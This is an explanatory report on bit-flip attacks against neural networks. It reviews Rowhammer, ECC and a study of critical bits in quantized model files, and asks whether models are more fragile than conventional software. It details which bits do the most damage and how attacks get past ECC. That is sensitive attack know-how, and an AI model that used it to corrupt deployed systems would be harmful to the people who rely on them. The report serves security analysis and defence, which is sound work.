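# Are neural networks more vulnerable to bit-flip attacks than other software, and what must protect them?

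## How memory bits flip and what a running model keeps in memory

A computer stores programs and data in memory as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A bit flips when it changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without a program writing to it. Some flips are accidents. In a bit-flip attack, someone causes them deliberately to change what a program does.

A neural network is a program that computes its answers, such as the label of a picture or the next word of a text, from large arrays of numbers fixed during training. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference. In *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), Gongye and Fei concluded that neural network applications are at least as susceptible to bit-flip attacks as other applications, and perhaps more so, and that they need systematic protection. Here, "other applications" means conventional software such as servers, login tools, cryptographic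 libraries and operating systems.

### Memory cells and Rowhammer

Nearly all computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as main memory. DRAM stores each bit in a cell, which *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) describes as a capacitor that holds an electric charge and a transistor that connects the capacitor to a wire. In a "true cell", a charged capacitor represents 1 and an empty one represents 0, while an "anti-cell" uses the opposite code. Cells sit in rows, and the memory opens a whole row to access any data in it.

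Capacitors leak charge. Some cells lose their data within milliseconds and others hold it for hours, so the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between processor and memory, must refresh every row on a schedule by restoring its charge. *MORDOR* (Makeenkova, Olgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual refresh period as 64 milliseconds for DDR4 memory and 32 for the newer DDR5. A bit is safe if its cell keeps enough charge until the next refresh.

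Rowhammer is a hardware weakness that can make memory cells lose their data despite being refreshed. Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and doing this rapidly and repeatedly drains some of their cells before the next refresh. *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026) attributes much of this drain to stray electrons, some of which reach a neighbouring cell and make it leak faster. Once the cell's voltage falls below half the supply voltage, a stored 1 reads as 0.

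In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) summarize the 2014 experiments that first documented the effect in the academic literature. The experiments covered 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and produced flips in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. True cells flipped only from 1 to 0 and anti-cells only from 0 to 1, as expected if the cells were losing charge. Refreshing the modules more often reduced the errors, and eliminated them at intervals of 8 milliseconds or less. Chips have since become more vulnerable to flips as manufacturers shrank the cells. According to Makeenkova and colleagues, the number of row openings needed to cause a flip fell by more than a factor of ten in less than a decade.

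Rowhammer is a security problem because it lets a program change another program's memory without writing to it. Operating systems and processors keep programs apart by checking which parts of memory each may read or write. A Rowhammer program passes those checks because it only accesses its own memory. But these accesses have an electrical side effect, which the checks do not cover, that can flip bits in a neighboring row. That row may hold the data of another program or of another customer's virtual machine. In *Retrospective*, a look back at the 2014 work, Mutlu (2023) recalls that a simple program with ordinary user rights caused flips on several real systems.

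An attacker cannot flip just any bit, however. *JENGA* (2026) notes that typically only a sparse subset of cells is vulnerable. In the worst module that Kim and colleagues tested, about one cell in 1,700 flipped; the worst modules from the other two manufacturers had about one in 6,700 and one in 53,000. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) points out that each memory device also has its own set of flippable locations, so knowledge of one chip does not carry over to the next. Within a single chip, the pattern is fairly stable. More than 70% of the cells that failed in Kim and colleagues' tests failed in all ten rounds. But each cell can flip in only one direction, so a flippable cell is useless to an attacker if its bit already has the value the flip would produce.

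### Accidents and other causes

Memory bits also flip by accident, and did so before Rowhammer. In *CHAOS*, Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cosmic ray that strikes memory and changes a bit, an error that lasts until the next write to that location. They class such faults as transient, as opposed to intermittent (a loose solder joint that misbehaves at certain temperatures) or permanent (a burnt-out transistor). A Rowhammer flip likewise leaves the hardware undamaged, and the wrong value stays until something overwrites it. A neural network's weights can stay wrong for a long time because the program loads them once and afterwards only reads them.

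The rate of accidental memory errors depends heavily on the type of memory. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two large fleets. ByteDance's servers, which use DDR4 memory, averaged 0.07 errors per device per month, while Huawei's AI accelerators, which use stacked HBM2 memory, averaged 35. The machines and their workloads also differed, so the gap of roughly 500 times is only a rough guide.

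Accidental flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, hit bits at random, so the expected harm depends on what share of all bits matters. An attacker can look for the bits that matter most and needs only a few of them to be stored in cells that can be flipped. A model might therefore survive thousands of random flips but fail after one chosen flip.

Attackers can also cause faults without Rowhammer. Gongye and Fei list electromagnetic pulses, laser beams, clock glitches and voltage fluctuations. Some of these flip single bits, while others cause random faults in memory or computation.

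### Error-correcting codes

The standard protection against accidental flips is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The simplest related scheme adds a single parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, so the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. ECC uses several such checks over overlapping groups of bits. The combination of checks that fail identifies the flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back. A common layout adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data.

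Codes of this kind correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. When the machine detects an error it can't correct, it usually has to stop the program. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run of Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions, about one every 18 hours.

The guarantee does not cover three wrong bits. Three flips can produce the same check result as one flip somewhere else, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and reports the error as fixed. Independent accidents rarely put three errors into one small group of bits, but Rowhammer errors can cluster. Kim and colleagues found as many as four in a single cache line, the small block that a processor fetches from memory at one time, and concluded that simple ECC cannot prevent all Rowhammer errors. In August 2026 The Hacker News, in *New GPUThor Rowhammer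 Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, reported an attack that gets past ECC on NVIDIA workstation GPUs. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, note that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default because it takes up memory and reduces speed.

### The parts of a deployed model

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights and biases together are the model's parameters. Discussions of bit flips in neural networks have mostly been about parameters, but a running model consists of more than these.

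Gongye and Fei took apart a very small example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits, compiled for an accelerator chip from AMD-Xilinx. The file has about 5,800 bytes:

| Part of the file | What it holds | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | The trained parameters | 568 |
| Code | Instructions for three layers, with scaling factors embedded in them | 1,672 |
| Configuration | Probably settings for the accelerator, including array sizes | 1,024 |
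| Name and symbol tables | Names of layers and file regions, and where to find them | 1,776 |
| File footer | Information for loading and linking the file | 764 |

The parameters make up about a tenth of this file, a share that low only in tiny models. A language model with 8 billion two-byte weights needs 16 gigabytes for the weights alone, and its names and headers take up very little space by comparison. Those small parts can still be essential, because the software that runs the digit network looks up the input and output layers by name and stops if a single flipped bit changes either name.

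The layout of a model file also depends on its format. Gongye and Fei saved the same network as a 26.4-kilobyte file in TorchScript, a format of the PyTorch framework. Its code is in a high-level language that another program interprets, and its scaling factors (the numbers that convert a layer's small integers to and from real values) are stored with the data. The AMD-Xilinx file stores them inside the instructions, so a check of the data region alone would protect them only in the TorchScript file.

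Other parts of a running model are stored outside the model file. Much inference software calls shared libraries, which are collections of general mathematical routines. The operating system can keep one copy of a library in memory for several programs to share. "Model code" here means the machine instructions that carry out inference, whether they come from a compiled model or a shared library.

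A running model also keeps working data in memory, the intermediate results of its computation. Most of these are short-lived, but a large language model keeps some in a KV cache so that it need not process the same text again. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, vLLM computes the cached results once and lets every request read the same copy. By convention, vLLM never rewrites a finished block of cached results, but neither the hardware nor the operating system enforces this. vLLM also doesn't check the block's contents, so one flip reaches every later request with the same opening for as long as the block stays in the cache.

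### Why the number format matters

The harm that a flip does to a parameter depends on how the computer writes the number. The traditional format for neural networks is 32-bit floating point, which resembles scientific notation. One bit gives the sign *s*, eight bits give an exponent *e*, and 23 bits give the fraction *m*, or mantissa. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.*m*

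The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Ko and colleagues work through the same case in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has the same exponent range and that many current models use. Flips in the other fields change the number far less. Flipping the sign of 0.5 gives −0.5, and flipping the top mantissa bit gives 0.75. No single mantissa flip can change a number by more than half its size.

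The damage also depends on the direction of the flip. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and most weights are small, so the flip that makes a weight huge is usually from 0 to 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, which limits the damage. A memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 therefore cannot make a small weight huge in this way.

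Quantization removes the exponent from most parameters by storing weights as small integers, usually of 8 bits, which saves memory and makes the arithmetic faster. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and its top bit counts as −128. Flipping that bit turns 3 (00000011) into −125 (10000011). If each integer step stands for 0.01, the weight moves from 0.03 to −1.25. That is a large error for a small weight, but no single flip in such an integer can move the weight by more than 1.28, whereas a flip in a floating-point weight can move it by a practically unlimited amount.

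The scaling factors bring back some of the danger, because a wrong factor can distort a whole layer, while a wrong weight changes only one term in a sum. In Gongye and Fei's notation, a layer multiplies its real weights *W* by a factor *s*<sub>w</sub> and its inputs *I* by a factor *s*<sub>i</sub>, and rounds both to integers. (The step of 0.01 above corresponds to *s*<sub>w</sub> = 100.) The product of the integers is about *s*<sub>w</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> times the true product *WI* and needs up to 32 bits, so the layer divides it by a further scaling factor to fit the result into 8 bits for the next layer. In one of their examples this divisor is 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping its top bit leaves 6, which makes the layer's outputs about 22 times too large, and most of them are clipped at the two ends of the 8-bit range.

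Quantized models also tend to keep a few small tensors, such as biases or normalization weights, in a high-precision number format. On ordinary processors, the scaling factors are often 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose exponent bits can be flipped.

### What a flip can do

A flip has four possible outcomes. It may have no effect, because the program never reads the bit again or because the change is too small to alter the result. It may cause a silent error, which is a wrong result with no crash or warning. It may crash the program, or it may cause a lock-up, in which the program or the whole device stops responding.

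Which of these occurs depends partly on the hardware. *BitIR* (2026) injected faults into GPU programs and found that 7.1% of its runs hung on Intel hardware, against 0.5% on NVIDIA's and 0.2% on AMD's. It rates silent corruption as the most dangerous outcome in operation, because the program finishes and nobody has a reason to distrust the output. Physical attacks on accelerators can also corrupt output silently. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that after some electromagnetic pulses aimed at a plug-in accelerator, inference completed and returned corrupted numbers as if they were valid. Pulses could also corrupt a loaded model while the device was idle.

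A bit flip can change a language model's answer without making it wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in the shared cache of an 8-billion-parameter model. Among previously correct answers that changed after a flip in the top mantissa bit, 2.3% became wrong on a set of programming problems and 59% on a set of trivia questions. A model can write working code in many ways, but a trivia answer that changes usually becomes a different, wrong fact.

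## The claim, the study behind it and what "more susceptible" can mean

When Gongye and Fei began their study, researchers widely believed, from experiments on weights, that quantized models were hard to damage with bit flips. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) had tested 19 image classifiers and found that nearly half of the weights in a floating-point model were so sensitive that flipping the top exponent bit of any one of them could severely damage the model. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so quantization removes this weakness. Some researchers therefore proposed quantization as a defence. Others ran accelerator chips at low voltage to save power, because they believed the resulting errors in the weights did no harm.

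Gongye and Fei objected that earlier studies had left out most parts of a deployed model other than its weights. They set out to learn what happens when a single bit flips anywhere in the model file.

### The experiment

They trained their digit network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a dense layer that scores the ten possible digits. They quantized it to 8-bit integers and compiled it for the DPU, an accelerator that AMD-Xilinx supplies for its reprogrammable chips and that Subaru uses in production cars. The compiled model classified 93.12% of the test images correctly.

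The file is 5.8 kilobytes, or about 46,000 bits. For each bit, they made a copy of the file with only that bit flipped, loaded it onto a small development board and, if it ran, tested it on 10,000 images. The board froze about 3,800 times, judging by their percentages, so they had a second computer watch it and reset it automatically. They edited the file directly instead of attacking memory, so they measured what a successful attack would do, but not how hard it would be to carry out.

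If *A* is the original accuracy and *a* the accuracy after the flip, the relative loss is

*D* = 1 − *a*/*A*

They called a loss severe if *D* was 0.2 or more, which for this model means an accuracy of about 74.5% or lower. Guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so *D* cannot sensibly exceed 0.89. A critical bit, which Gongye and Fei call a single point of failure, is one whose flip alone causes a crash, a lock-up or a severe loss of accuracy.

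They then repeated the test with the 26.4-kilobyte TorchScript version on a desktop computer with an Intel processor.

| Result of flipping one bit | DPU file | TorchScript file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Minor loss of accuracy | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Severe loss of accuracy | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Program crashes or refuses to run | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Device locks up | 8.1% | 0.3% |

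The last three rows add up to 21.3% for the DPU file and 40.4% for the TorchScript file. Gongye and Fei put the DPU figure at about 25% in their abstract, but elsewhere they write "approximately 20%" or "about one-fifth". Their data support the lower figure.

The share of bits that are critical is twice as high in one file as in the other. That file is also larger, so it has about nine times as many critical bits in total (some 85,000 against 9,750). Both files hold the same network, so the file format must account for the difference.

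### Where the critical bits are

Gongye and Fei also report the share of bits that are critical in each region of the DPU file. Multiplying that share by the region's size gives the approximate number of critical bits.

| Region of the DPU file | Bytes | Critical share | Critical bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% | 15 |
| Code, first convolutional layer | 912 | 22.16% | 1,617 |
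| Code, second convolutional layer | 448 | 34.51% | 1,237 |
| Code, dense layer | 312 | 34.38% | 858 |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13.23% | 1,084 |
| Names of layers and other symbols | 544 | 7.72% | 336 |
| Symbol table | 432 | 16.09% | 556 |
| Names of file regions | 800 | 26.02% | 1,665 |
| File footer | 764 | 38.99% | 2,383 |
| Whole file | 5,804 | 21.0% | 9,751 |

The weights are as robust as earlier work had suggested. Flips in them barely changed the accuracy, and none caused a crash or a lock-up. The exceptions were flips in the ten output-layer biases, one for each digit. Flipping either of the top two bits of one of these biases reduced accuracy sharply, in the worst case to 46.28%. But the whole region has only 15 critical bits, so flips in at least five of these 20 top bits fell short of the 20% threshold.

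The code is much more fragile. Flips in certain bytes of some instructions froze the board. Gongye and Fei suspect that these instructions move data in and out of memory, so that a wrong address corrupts something the system needs. They could not read the code to confirm this because the instruction format is proprietary. Flips in other instructions left the program running with poor accuracy. They also identified some bytes in the configuration region as array sizes, and flipping those had no effect.

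About half of the critical bits are in the names, the symbol table and the footer, which have little to do with neural networks. The DPU file follows ELF, the standard format for compiled programs on Linux, so ordinary Linux programs have the same kinds of tables and can also fail to load if one is damaged.

Something similar probably holds for TorchScript. In the file's header, which is part of its code, 88.94% of the bits are critical, and Gongye and Fei found similar rates in the other code regions. They attribute this to the high-level language. An interpreter has to parse the text before running it, and one wrong character is often enough to make it fail. One would expect the same of many other programs distributed as scripts. Only 1.37% of the bits are critical in the region that holds the parameters and scaling factors.

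### The scaling factors

Much of this damage depends on the file format, so Gongye and Fei looked for a weakness that nearly all quantized models would share. They focused on the scaling factors because flipping exponent bits in them had done serious harm in the TorchScript file. To find the scaling factors in the DPU file, they compiled many models with the same architecture and compared the files in blocks of four bytes. The code differed only between models with different scaling factors, and only in a few places, so those places had to contain the scaling factors. They matched blocks in which flips had ruined the accuracy.

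In the earlier example, where one flip changes a divisor from 134 to 6, the clipped outputs carry much less information about the image. Gongye and Fei measured the outputs' entropy, roughly the number of bits of information in a typical output value, and found that it fell from 4.9 to 2.0. The digit classifier then did no better than guessing.

Gongye and Fei repeated the test on two much larger image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Before the bit flips, the quantized models were 72.2% and 77.3% accurate, respectively. They flipped the top bit of one layer's scaling factor at a time. More than half of these flips in ResNet-18, and 35% in ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

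Flips in early layers did more harm than flips in late ones, and every second layer was less sensitive than its neighbours. Gongye and Fei attribute the first pattern to later layers being unable to restore information that an early one has lost. They attribute the second to the shortcuts built into these networks, which carry part of the signal around a layer. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately, for example by removing the shortcuts.

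This is the study's most general result. It does not depend on the DPU's file format, and it concerns scaling factors, which are specific to quantized networks. The test flipped only one bit in each of 17 scaling factors in ResNet-18, which has more than 11 million weights.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found the same concentration of damage in other small parts of quantized models. In their version of ResNet-18, a random flip in a high-precision tensor, such as a layer's biases, reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in an 8-bit tensor. Across the six image and audio classifiers they tested, the 8-bit tensors held 90.3% to 99.8% of all parameter bits.

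### What the experiment leaves open

Gongye and Fei acknowledge that their percentages are specific to the two implementations they tested. To check whether the result was peculiar to one tiny model, they tested a second DPU model and found a similar proportion of critical bits, but that model was also tiny, at 10.1 kilobytes. They could not work out what many of the critical bits in the DPU code do, so they could not tell whether other accelerators have equivalents.

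The experiment also flipped each bit before the program loaded the file, whereas an attacker would often attack a model that is already running. The accelerator reads its instructions and weights from main memory for every image, so a later flip there can do the same harm. But the program looks up a layer's name while starting, and a flip in the name after that may have no effect. The instructions and weights alone contain about 3,700 critical bits, which is still 21% of their total but well under half of the 9,750 in the file. For TorchScript the reduction is probably larger, because nearly all of its critical bits caused crashes, and many of those must have happened while the interpreter was first reading the file. Flips in the file itself, or in a copy that the operating system keeps in memory, would still affect the next start.

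### Two versions of the claim

Gongye and Fei draw a comparative conclusion from these results, but they word it in two ways. In the introduction, they call quantized models "as susceptible, if not more so, as other floating-point models". In the conclusion, they make the same judgement about neural network applications compared with "other applications". The second claim is much bigger, because it compares neural networks with all other software rather than comparing two kinds of neural network.

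Gongye and Fei tested neither comparison, because they injected faults only into quantized models. They rely on Hong and colleagues' earlier finding for floating-point models and give no figures for conventional software.

If nearly half of a floating-point model's 32-bit weights have one critical bit each, then roughly 1.5% of its weight bits are critical. In the quantized models, the share is 0.33% for the DPU file's weights and biases and 1.37% for TorchScript's, including the scaling factors. On this evidence, quantized parameters are somewhat less fragile than floating-point ones, but small differences mean little because the studies used different thresholds for serious damage.

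The much higher figure of 21% covers the whole DPU file, including its code and tables. Floating-point models also have code and tables, but Hong and colleagues tested only parameters, so comparing 21% with 1.5% would set a whole file against part of one. Gongye and Fei show that a single flip can still damage a quantized model, but they do not show whether quantization makes a model more vulnerable than its floating-point version.

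The study has only indirect evidence on how neural networks compare with other applications, and some of it counts against the claim that they are more susceptible. According to the regional figures, about half of the DPU file's critical bits are in tables that ordinary compiled programs also have.

### The argument in steps

The paper's case for protection can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

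1. Many bits in a deployed neural network are critical.
2. Conventional software does not have a larger problem of the same kind.
3. Attackers can cause the flips.
4. Existing defences miss much of what needs protecting.
5. Therefore neural network applications need systematic protection.

Gongye and Fei provide measurements only for the first premise. They support the claim about attackers by citing Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 memory, attacks that get past ECC, and an earlier attack that reduced models to random guessing. They call it "straightforward" for an attacker to flip a bit. They base their argument about defences on a review of published methods, most of which protect weights, which make up about a tenth of the DPU file.

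The conclusion that neural networks need protection does not depend on the comparison with conventional software. Even if a neural network were only half as susceptible as a login tool, it would need protection if attackers could reach a critical bit and no defence covered it. The comparison does affect the choice of protection. If all software has much the same weakness, the sensible remedy may be memory whose bits do not flip, which would protect everything at once. A weakness peculiar to neural networks would be a reason to build defences into the models.

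The first premise refers to "many" critical bits, but an attacker may need only one, provided they can reach it. A model with ten critical bits in easily flipped memory cells is more vulnerable than one with ten thousand in cells that never flip.

### Six things to measure

"More susceptible" can refer to several quantities. The critical share is the percentage of a program's bits that are critical, and the critical count is the number of those bits. Flips needed is the smallest number of chosen flips an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. Exposure is the chance that flippable memory cells hold bits that matter. Harm is how bad the result is for people who depend on the program. Detectability is how likely someone is to notice the problem.

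Gongye and Fei mostly report the critical share, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of the program does serious damage. But a larger program is hit by more flips, and the share does not reflect that.

*Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) shows how misleading a failure percentage can be. Its example is a program that stores the letters "Hi" and then prints them. The program runs for 8 steps and uses 16 bits of memory, so a flip could occur at 128 combinations of step and bit. In 48 of them, or 37.5%, the output is wrong. Adding four do-nothing instructions at the start lengthens the run to 12 steps and raises the number of combinations to 192, but only the same 48 cause wrong output. The failure share drops to 25%, although the program is no safer.

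They explain the effect with a short calculation. Let *w* be the number of combinations, *F* the number that cause a failure and *g* the very small chance of a flip at any one of them. The chance that a flip hits the program during a run is about *gw*, and the chance that it then causes a failure is *F*/*w*. Multiplying the two gives

*P*(failure) ≈ *gw* × *F*/*w* = *gF*

The size of the program cancels out, so for random accidents the number of harmful faults is what matters.

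The problem also occurs in practice. Schirmeier and colleagues added checksums and duplicate data to a small test program to protect it, but this made failures more likely. The protected version ran about 32 times as long and used almost twice as much memory, and the number of harmful faults rose nearly sixfold, even though the share of harmless faults rose from 87.07% to 98.76%.

The TorchScript file contains the same kind of padding. According to Gongye and Fei, it has debugging data that takes up as much space as the code and isn't used in inference. Deleting that data would raise the critical share from about 40% to about 80% without making the model easier to break.

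Schirmeier and colleagues count time as well as bits because data that stays in memory longer has more time to suffer a flip. Gongye and Fei's figures don't account for time, so a name that the program reads once at startup counts as much as a weight that it reads for months.

### How the measures disagree

Real models are thousands of times larger than the digit classifier, and most of the extra size is weights. If the DPU file's weights and biases grew from 568 bytes to 25 megabytes, with the same 0.33% of their bits critical and everything else unchanged, they would contain 660,000 critical bits out of 200 million. The 9,736 critical bits in the rest of the file would bring the total to about 670,000. The file would then have almost 70 times as many critical bits as before, but their share of all its bits would have fallen from 21% to about 0.33%.

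Both assumptions are simplifications. Gongye and Fei found that DPU code gets longer as a layer does more arithmetic, so a larger model would have more code and more critical bits in that code. The 0.33% is more likely to be too high, because the damaging flips they describe in this region were in the output layer's biases, and a large model has few of those compared with its weights. If the added weights had no critical bits, the number of critical bits would stay near 9,750 and the share would fall to 0.005%.

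The next table compares the enlarged model with the two real files. The exposure row assumes memory like that of the server where Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack, in which 37.4 of every million bits were flippable. It also assumes that flippable cells are scattered at random and that half of them can't change the bit they hold because they flip only in the other direction. If *N* bits are critical and a fraction *p* of cells can flip the bit they hold, the chance that at least one critical bit can be flipped is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

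| | DPU file | DPU file with 25 MB of weights | TorchScript file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical share | 21% | 0.33% | 40% |
| Critical count | 9,750 | 670,000 | 85,000 |
| Exposure: at least one critical bit over a usable cell | 17% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Flips needed for some critical outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of bits that cause severe accuracy loss without a crash | 4.5% | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Number of such bits | 2,100 | 662,000 | 200 |

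Of the three, the TorchScript file has the largest share of critical bits and the enlarged model the smallest, but the enlarged model has the most critical bits and the highest exposure. The original DPU file has the largest share of bits that silently ruin accuracy. The number of flips needed is the same for all three.

Exposure also depends on whether the attack needs specific bits. Abumandour and colleagues calculated an attacker's chance of finding suitable cells in a gigabyte of very resistant memory, where one bit in every hundred million can be flipped. The chance is 0.26% if the attack requires one exact bit, and about 2 in 10^113 if it requires 28 exact bits, the average that an earlier attack needed on one small model. But if any bit in the model's high-precision tensors will do, the chance is at least 94.8% for each of the six models they considered. These tensors are a small part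 of a model, so a model can have a low critical share and still be highly exposed and need few flips. The calculation covers only the first useful flip, and most of their attacks needed several.

The figures for accuracy loss matter because a loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a crash. When a program crashes, its operator usually notices and restarts it, which loads a fresh copy of the model. A classifier that has silently become useless may go on answering until someone checks its results. The TorchScript format has an advantage here, because most of its critical flips stop the program before it can give a wrong answer. The harm also depends on what people use the model for, since a loss of accuracy that is only a nuisance in an app that sorts holiday photographs is dangerous in a car.

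Even the critical share depends on the definition of "critical". *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, an article about the 2019 experiments, sets the threshold at an accuracy drop of more than 10%, because attackers had previously struggled to cause that much damage. Under a similar threshold, some of the DPU flips that Gongye and Fei class as minor would count as critical, and the share would be between 21% and 36%.

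In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked the machine code of compiled models and used a stricter definition of a critical bit. They counted a bit only if flipping it reduced the model to random guessing without a crash, because their attacker wants the model to keep running. By that definition, the critical share would be at most 4.5% for the DPU file and at most 0.1% for the TorchScript file. Their data also show that a model with a smaller critical share can have more critical bits. The code of LeNet, a small digit classifier, had a critical share of 2.52%, or 1,733 bits. The code of a quantized version of DenseNet121, a much larger image classifier, had a critical share of only 0.52%, or 13,944 bits.

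### Can models and other programs be compared at all?

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues argue against comparing bit-flip attacks on neural networks with attacks on other programs, because the goals differ and the results could be questionable. An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier can measure success by how far its accuracy falls. Someone attacking a login tool wants to get in, and someone attacking a cryptographic library may want a secret key. These attacks have no common scale for comparing how much each achieved.

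They do make one comparison, however, in the passage the footnote belongs to. They explain that attacks on the code of ordinary programs are hard to automate because such programs vary so much, whereas a model's accuracy gives an attacker a simple test to run on every bit. This, they write, makes attacks on models "more scalable and practical". If so, models are more susceptible at least in that an attacker needs less effort to find the right bit.

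One could answer the objection by comparing programs on only one type of outcome. Schirmeier and colleagues advise something similar, counting silent errors and timeouts separately. But they were comparing versions of the same program, and the method is harder to apply to programs that do different jobs.

Comparing neural networks with other software works best for crashes and lock-ups, because any program can crash and a crash means much the same thing in a web server as in an image classifier. One could flip every bit of both programs and count the crashes, but the conditions would have to match, because flips in a stored file before loading, as in Gongye and Fei's experiment, are not comparable with flips in the memory of a running server. The result would concern only availability, and an hour without one program may do more harm than an hour without the other.

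Silent errors are harder to compare. When a program has only one correct output, Schirmeier and colleagues count any deviation from it as a failure. But a classifier makes mistakes even without a fault, and Gongye and Fei's digit model misread about 7% of the test images before any bits were flipped. In the DPU file, 19.4% of the bits can cause a silent error if any loss of accuracy counts as one, but only 4.5% can if the loss must be severe. The choice of threshold could determine whether the network looks more or less vulnerable than a compression tool or a database, so a fair study would have to report results for several thresholds. The problem is worse for language models because a question can have many right answers.

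The reply is weakest when the attacker wants something specific. Flipping a bit in an operating system might give an attacker administrator rights, which a digit classifier cannot grant. Sometimes the decisions the programs make offer a closer match. A login tool that accepts a wrong password and a face-recognition system that admits a stranger have both let in the wrong person, so it makes sense to compare how many flips each failure requires and how likely an attacker is to be able to reach those bits. A stolen encryption key has no obvious counterpart in an image classifier.

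The objection therefore rules out a single ranking of all neural networks against all other software, which the broader wording of Gongye and Fei's claim in effect makes. It still allows narrower comparisons in which the outcome, the moment of the flip and the attacker's abilities are the same for both programs.

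## Random bit flips in models and in conventional programs

The main objection to comparing models with other software does not apply to accidental flips, because no attacker is pursuing a goal. An experimenter can subject a web server and a neural network to the same random faults and count how often each crashes or gives a wrong result. These counts directly measure the risk from accidents, but they are only a rough guide to the risk from attacks, which target the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

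### Fault injection and beam testing

Most studies use fault injection, in which a tool flips a bit in a program and the experimenter compares the result with a fault-free run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool's speed and the faults it covers depend on where it flips the bit. Some tools flip bits in a network's weights or in the intermediate values passed between layers. They are fast, but they do not cover the machine instructions that fetch and store those numbers. NVBitFI, a fault injector for NVIDIA GPUs, works at the level of instructions and flips bits in registers, the small stores that hold the values an instruction is using. A simulation of the chip's internal design covers still more, but it can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and the designs of the newest chips are usually secret.

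In beam testing, experimenters run a program on a real chip in an intense beam of neutrons, which delivers the equivalent of a very long period of natural radiation in a short test. The neutron experiments that Fernandes dos Santos, Kumas Sastry Hari and colleagues describe in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* amount to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. A beam gives realistic error rates, but it does not reveal where a fault began or how it spread. Software fault injection can trace faults, but *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that its results may be unrealistic, because it reaches only part of the hardware and often assumes that a fault flips just one or two bits.

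### Vulnerability factors

Engineers summarize such tests with a vulnerability factor, the share of faults that change a program's outcome. The architectural vulnerability factor applies to the bits of a hardware structure, such as a set of registers. The program vulnerability factor applies to the bits that the program can use, which separates the program's contribution from the chip's.

For example, if a program runs for 10 steps and uses an 8-bit register, a single flip can occur at 80 combinations of bit and step. The program writes a number into the register at the end of step 2 and reads it for the last time at the end of step 5. Only flips during steps 3, 4 and 5 can matter, because the program overwrites earlier ones and never reads later ones. If every bit of the number affects the result, 24 of the 80 combinations are harmful and the factor is 30%. If the program only checks whether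 the number is odd or even, one bit matters, and the factor falls to 3 in 80, or 3.75%. If radiation flipped a bit in this register 100 times in a billion hours, the first program would fail 30 times and the second about 4 times.

A vulnerability factor is a percentage, so it has the drawback Schirmeier and colleagues identified. A larger or slower program can have a lower factor and still fail more often.

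### Operating systems and Java programs

Messer, Bernadat and colleagues (2004) reported an early test of ordinary software in *Susceptibility of Commodity Systems and Software to Memory Soft Errors*. They ran two workloads on a 500 MHz Pentium III computer with Linux. One served web pages while repeatedly compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the other ran a benchmark on a MySQL database.

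To avoid constant reboots, Messer and colleagues simulated memory errors without changing any data. They picked a random memory address, had the processor report the first access to it, and worked out what would have happened if the address had held an error. Over 110 hours they simulated 8,624 errors, and in 1,774 cases the software accessed the address before a time limit expired. In 74% of those cases, the first access was a write, which would have erased the error. In 16%, the software read memory belonging to a user's program, so the operating system could have stopped that program and kept running. The remaining 10% were reads of the kernel's memory, which the researchers classed as fatal to the system.

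They assumed that the hardware would detect the error and raise an alarm, so they called an error fatal if it would force a reboot. An undetected flip in the same place might do less damage. They note, for example, that damage to logs or statistical counters should not bring a system down.

The result also depends on how long the errors are observed. In the web server workload, the software touched 55% of the errors within two minutes and 85% within half an hour. About 8% of the touched errors were fatal, so roughly 4% of all errors were fatal within two minutes and 7% within half an hour.

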